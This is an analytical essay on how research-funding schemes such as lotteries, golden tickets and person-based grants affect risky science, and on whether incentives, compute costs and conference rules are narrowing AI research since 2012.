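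In autumn 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany added a lottery to Experiment!, a scheme of small grants for risky ideas. Of 594 applications, 119 made the shortlist. A jury of eight approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the lottery. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that the scheme ended up with higher shares of women and early-career researchers among its grantees. It also reports that the projects chosen by lottery did as well as those chosen by the jury in numbers of publications and patent applications.

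So the jury was apparently no better than chance at picking the more productive projects, at least among proposals that were already good. But papers and patents are poor measures of risk, and everybody in the comparison had applied to a scheme for risky work. Four in five applications had also failed before the jury or the draw, and a preference for conventional ideas could easily have affected that stage. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* does report grantees saying that the draw helps niche subjects, because juries tend to come from the big disciplines.

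Better evidence comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. A board checks whether the ideas are plausible, a jury decides which proposals deserve funding, and a draw settles some of the final choices. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, evaluated it for the fund, and Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, summarised the results:

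- Citations to the applicants' earlier papers mattered less for winning than in the fund's ordinary grants, while unusual combinations of fields in those papers mattered more.
- Citations to the funded work varied significantly more than they did for the fund's ordinary grants.
- About a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original aims, although most of the winners had no trouble publishing.

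The first result partly follows from the method, because a draw ignores applicants' citations. A draw also ignores novelty, so it can remove a penalty on novel applicants but cannot favour them. Any preference for novelty must have come from the jury or the board. Riskier work would probably produce a wider spread of citations, but so might the programme's small, short grants, or applicants who saved their strangest ideas for it. Vingre reports that researchers felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas there than in ordinary applications, where they would try to make their projects look free of risk. This is fairly direct evidence that the rules changed what people proposed, although it comes from interviews with people who had reason to like the programme.

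Other lotteries have been too small to change much. In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, a Swiss National Science Foundation study, panels used a draw for 8 of 134 applications. A tie-breaker this rare can make close decisions fairer but won't alter what a funder supports. Most funders' aim in using a draw is fairness, according to a study cited in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are small and meant for unconventional ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a quarter of the applicants surveyed thought the draw was inappropriate. Applicants were less supportive of draws for other kinds of grants, and winners liked them more than losers did.

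### Letting one reviewer decide

A lottery gives an unpopular proposal the same chance as any other in the pool. A "golden ticket" instead lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the others would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. According to Aarhus University's *New Research Project*, reviewers score anonymised proposals independently, and each may choose one for support whatever the others think. The foundation argues that consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that seem unripe or even naive at first.

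Such tickets could rescue many proposals. In Swiss votes that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. Research on the Danish programme has covered how grantees feel about risk, for instance through interviews with 24 of them at Aarhus University, but nobody has published an evaluation of whether the proposals that reviewers rescued turned out better than others.

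Wang looked for an answer in the records of ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejections. Wang supposed that ICLR had accepted a few more papers, used several rules to choose them from the 10,625 rejected between 2017 and 2024, and checked which rule's choices later had the most citations. One rule chose the papers with the highest average score. Another was meant to find papers with a lone supporter, and ranked them by how far the highest score stood above the second-highest. A paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 has the same average as one with four 5s, but the lone-supporter rule ranks it much higher.

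With room for 10% more papers, those chosen by the average-score rule ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations for their year than papers drawn at random. Those chosen by the lone-supporter rule ranked 1.1 points lower than the random papers, a difference that could be chance. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer who rated it above the estimated acceptance line. Their later citations were almost identical.

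This counts against the simplest argument for golden tickets, that a lone high score contains information which averaging discards. It counts less against the tickets themselves, because a reviewer with only one would presumably save it for something they really believed in, and a score doesn't show that. Wang could also find citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and compared averages, whereas a ticket is meant to catch the rare enormous success. Finally, conference reviewers judge finished papers, so by Gross and Bergstrom's argument the enthusiast's private belief has already had its effect, through the author's decision to do the work.

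The one comparison involving real money comes from ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's version of DARPA, where programme directors can overrule the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney, whom Wang cites, found that directors favoured proposals that had divided the reviewers, and that the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. That suggests giving directors discretion can get divisive proposals funded with little short-term loss in performance, though it isn't evidence of more breakthroughs.

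### What project grants do well

Azoulay and colleagues say their results are not a criticism of the NIH. A public agency has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, which is easier when it can point to a plan that reviewers approved. The Hughes reviews take a great deal of eminent scientists' time, and the quality of the advice might fall if the programme grew. Success with 73 outstanding people also does not show what the same terms would do for ordinary researchers.

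Project grants are more open to outsiders, too. A scientist can send the NIH a proposal without first winning one of a university's few nominations for Hughes funding. A funder can also judge a plan without seeing the applicant's name, as the Austrian and Danish schemes do, but it can't judge a person's record anonymously. *Theoretical research without projects* (2018), which proposes paying theorists according to their recent performance, acknowledges that a creative applicant could score badly and lose money they deserved. In the Hughes study, the best predictor of an appointment was the number of highly cited papers a scientist already had.

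Funding based on trust has both helped and hindered neural network research. The Canadian programme behind deep learning trusted Hinton to choose its members. ARPA also relied on trust when it informally funded a few favoured laboratories in the 1960s, which helped to shut neural networks out. But Rosenblatt also failed to get large sums from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which used peer review, so formal competition did not guarantee support either.

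Project grants can be looser in practice than on paper. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it. Four years later the reviewers renewed the grant and wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi said his NIH funding would have ended abruptly without strong results in time, and survivorship bias affects this story too. A 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, again cited by Wang, found signs that NIH renewal panels penalise investigators who change direction.

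### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American agencies have started to loosen their rules, for reasons that are partly scientific and partly political. Since December 2025, NSF has required only two reviews of a proposal instead of three, one of which can come from its own staff, and it can skip the panel discussion (Griffin, 2026, *NSF Slashes Minimum Peer Reviews from Three to Two in Quiet Overhaul*). An unusual proposal now has fewer sceptics to get past, but its chances depend more on one programme officer, and NSF's officers used little of the discretion they had under an earlier scheme for risky work.

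In July 2026 the White House report recommended golden tickets, more funding of people and a unit in every science agency to test funding methods. It says golden tickets help to "rescue high-risk breakthroughs", though no one has shown this yet. It also suggests a good test, in which the NIH would choose at random which review panels get the tickets and then follow the projects. The British government set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run studies of this kind. According to the White House report, the unit's first year of work covered partial lotteries, the consistency of reviewers, and distributed peer review, in which applicants typically review one another's proposals.

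NSF followed in August with $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities. It encouraged researchers to ask for up to five years of support where the science justified it, and said it would test whether changing award lengths and review methods led to better or more ambitious results. In September it announced an NSF Office of Metascience to do the testing. Granted's *NSF Grants* (2026) reports that a September memo introduced golden tickets across the agency's grant-making.

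Looser terms don't necessarily give researchers more freedom. The White House report argues that elected officials should set priorities and scientists should decide how to pursue them. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress accused the White House of overriding NSF's award decisions, and that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios denied it. If officials do intervene, researchers may avoid politically unwelcome topics, and that pressure would not show up in reviewers' scores.

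NSF is also awarding less money. Granted reports that by 12 September 2026 NSF had committed $6.3 billion to 6,200 grants, compared with $8.1 billion and 8,600 grants the year before. Francis Collins said of the NIH that review grows more conservative when funds are tight. If the same is true at NSF, a 28% fall in the number of grants could easily cancel out the benefit of a few golden tickets.

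## Pressure toward popular work in AI research since 2012

Neural networks are now the dominant approach, so the researchers who need funders willing to back unpopular ideas are mostly those who want to replace neural networks or do without them. One of them, the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, told the journalist James Somers in 2017 that he draws inspiration from backpropagation because its mathematics accomplished little for decades. He hoped his own work might succeed in the same way, perhaps in another couple of decades. If grants and career incentives generally push researchers toward conventional work, they should now work against people like Tenenbaum.

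### How concentrated the field is

The usual starting point is a study by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), *A narrowing of AI research?*, which opens with a quotation from Tenenbaum. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves) dating up to August 2020, and used software to sort them into topics. They then measured diversity in several ways. One measure is in effect the chance that two papers picked at random share a topic. If four topics have a quarter of the papers each, the chance is 25%. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, it is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01, or 52%. Another measure depends only on how different the topics are from one another, so this change would not affect it.

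Measures that took account of each topic's share showed diversity rising strongly after 2012, so the success of deep networks at first made AI research more varied. Diversity then levelled off from 2017, although some of the checks that Klinger and colleagues ran showed a decline.

Research involving companies was narrower than the rest on every measure. But when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, they found MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford among the narrowest, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Three of those universities were the centres of symbolic AI that ARPA favoured in the 1960s, so leading departments may concentrate on whatever is dominant at the time.

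*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

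Over the same three years, however, the total rose from 8,733 papers to 19,800. Papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Other topics' share fell, but their number of papers did not, much as seems to have happened to neural networks in the second decline. The count also hides concentration, because keywords describe subjects better than methods. A 2025 paper on machine translation probably uses the same kind of network as one on chatbots, and a diffusion model is a neural network too.

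Five conferences don't cover the whole field either. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) follows 150 topics and finds that journal articles lean toward older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers lean toward robotics and deep learning. It suggests that deep learning may have overshadowed other topics. But work on the older approaches continues in places that a count of top conferences would miss, as work on neural networks did in the 1970s.

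The trend may be limited to computing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the wording of papers before and after 2022. Physics and mathematics hardly changed, while computer science converged on deep learning and generative AI. The life sciences also seemed to narrow, but much of the similarity came from standard passages that biomedical journals require, so measures based on wording can mislead.

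### Who has the computers

Hinton could work on unpopular ideas in the 1990s with a modest computer, and the people he had to convince were testing their own methods on similar machines. That is no longer true. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate it grows about 4,000-fold during a five-year PhD. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that researchers can rent more, but 85% of those surveyed had no budget for it.

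Companies made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, found none from universities. The companies' share was over 90% in 2025, according to the United Nations University. These figures cover a small number of systems. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025, while the five conferences accepted nearly 20,000 papers that year. A new idea tested on four chips would probably not make such a list, so the figures show who can build large models rather than who has new ideas.

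Alternatives to today's networks have trouble competing with them. A researcher can show that an alternative works at a small scale, but a sceptic can reply that it might not work at a large one, and few universities can afford to find out. Current chips also suit current networks, which is the hardware problem that capsule networks ran into. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre for a national AI computing resource, but its organisers are still working out how it will run. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) quotes a figure of 70% for the share of new AI doctorates who go straight to industry.

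Dependence on companies may also affect AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says there is already evidence that this dependence has changed what safety researchers investigate. This is plausible, because a researcher who relies on a company for models or a salary has reason to pick problems that the company cares about and that give results soon. Older data from Klinger and colleagues show a roughly similar pattern. Companies published more than their share on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, while universities published more on law and ethics. But engineers can measure and fix a network's response to altered inputs, so starting there was sensible. A preference for tractable problems does harm only if too few people are left to work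 on the hard ones, and counting topics can't establish whether that has happened.

### Jones and LeCun

Llion Jones and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Earlier language networks, called recurrent networks, mostly read a text one word at a time, while a transformer takes in the whole passage at once and learns which words bear on which. In October 2025 Jones told the TED AI conference in San Francisco that the field had never had so much interest, money and talent, and that "this has somehow caused a narrowing of the research that we're doing" (transcript in TED Talks Daily, *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs*, 2026).

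Jones blames pressure from investors who want returns and from researchers trying to stand out in a crowd. He said that someone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing much the same thing, and keeps checking whether one has published first. Academics also feel this pressure when they have to choose between an interesting idea and a mediocre one that will get accepted: "the temptation is to go for the low-hanging fruit."

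This is close to a standard statement of the pressure claim, but Kitcher's credit-seekers would have left such a crowded method. Jones's researchers know about their rivals, so ignorance can't be why they stay. More likely, they need papers by a certain date, and a small improvement to a transformer is almost sure to produce a paper.

Jones's own example of the alternative is the "continuous thought machine," a network that borrows the idea of synchronised activity from the brain. An employee proposed it at Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that Jones co-founded, and Jones gave him a week to try it. The employee later told him that his previous employer, or his university before that, would probably have told him not to waste his time. NeurIPS selected the project for a spotlight. This is one success, picked by a founder who admits that offering freedom helps him recruit, but it also shows that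 a leading conference was willing to reward an unusual idea once somebody had tried it.

The origin of the transformer supports Jones's argument about freedom. He remembers the project growing out of lunch conversations at Google, with no pressure from management. The transformer's history gives less support to the claim about persistence, because this advance, the largest since 2012, came from well-paid people at a rich company who were working on a popular problem.

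Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had long led AI research, to start a company. He wants to build world models, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan. He and three colleagues write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that "homogeneity kills research." They find it understandable that research has concentrated on similar approaches, since shared tools and tests build momentum, but think this narrows the range of ideas being explored.

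Both men have companies to promote, and both already have an audience. They also want to replace one kind of neural network with another, so the orthodoxy they object to is much narrower than the one Hinton faced. Their complaints are weak evidence of how a young researcher who rejected neural networks altogether would fare.

### The case that people are following results

One reply to Jones is that researchers keep working on Transformers because they work well, and he makes part of this argument himself. He told the TED audience that Transformers are so good that they have stopped people from looking for something better: "If the current technology was worse, more people would be looking for better." He also told an interviewer for the Japanese bank MUFG that he had not "suddenly become anti-Transformer" and that researchers were still making major advances with Transformers in software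 engineering.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI, which Aaronson (2026) described the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Six years of progress have shown that students who chose to work on language models in 2020 chose well, and nobody needed to pressure them into it.

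Good results explain why the dominant methods are popular, but they don't show that the balance between popular and less popular work is right. Researchers who moved to support vector machines around 2000 were following results too, and the field still gained from the few who kept working on neural networks. But the field is now so large that one per cent of the 2025 papers at the five conferences would be about 200 papers, which is plenty to keep an idea alive. A lack of computing power for a convincing test is probably a more serious problem for today's alternatives than a lack of people.

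Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Anyone who commits ten years to a famous problem now also risks having a machine solve it first.

### New rules for theorists

Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and can't do efficiently, changed some of their career incentives in 2026 because of AI. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for the 2027 meeting because, as it explained in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the papers and their authors' names public, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. Even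 with the limit, STOC's list has 1,665 submissions, more than the committee expected.

Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, thought the limit might hurt students with an active adviser, who could run out of places for their papers. He also expected some authors to hold work back, since anyone can now build on a public submission before they do (*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, 2026).

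The machine learning conference ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major AI conference. Such a rule restricts newcomers the most. Newcomers such as Hopfield did a great deal to revive neural networks in the 1980s, although Hopfield needed only one paper to make his contribution.

Hiring may matter more. A group of theory faculty has asked departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends the guidelines. He complains that long before AI, young researchers were publishing the smallest result a conference would accept, and asks why it took AI to put quality ahead of quantity. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that the main German and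 Dutch funders already judge applicants on a few chosen papers, so "papers 4 up through infinity do not count" in these applications.

Suppose a researcher has time for six projects, and a safe project nearly always produces a modest paper. If a committee counts papers, the sixth safe project is worth as much as the first. If it reads only three, a researcher who already has three decent papers loses nothing by spending the remaining time on risky projects. Three projects with a 10% chance of success each give a 27% chance of at least one success, which could replace the weakest of the three papers. So a limit like this should weaken the pressure to choose safe projects, at least for people with time to spare after the third paper. It doesn't encourage unconventional projects, since all three papers can be on the most popular subject in the field.

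By contrast, Fortnow's November advice to job seekers, in Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), tells theorists not to shy away from AI and to discuss it in both their research and teaching statements, because departments need people to teach their new AI degrees. Student demand for these courses can pull researchers toward AI even if no reviewer dislikes unfashionable work.

### Hinton on what threatens new ideas

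Hinton told Scientific American in June 2026 that revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students. The 2012 image network fits that pattern, since Krizhevsky and Sutskever were his students, but the transformer, which came out of Google, does not.

The threats he listed in that interview were political. He said the Trump administration was making it harder and less attractive for foreign students to come to the United States, attacking the leading universities and cutting off grants it had already awarded. He also said that much of the American advantage in science had come from immigrants, and that he would advise a young scientist who is not an American citizen to be very cautious about working there. Hinton is hardly neutral, since he left the country in 1987 partly over its politics, but losing foreign students would still leave fewer people there to take on any project,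 safe or risky.

When asked what made him optimistic, he answered, "The midterms." Fortnow, writing just after those elections, doubted they would change much for at least two years. He expected no improvement in visa policy while Trump remained president, and thought Congress could restore science funding but might take years to do it. He thought the strongest theory students would still find good jobs, but those in the tier below would have a harder time than before.
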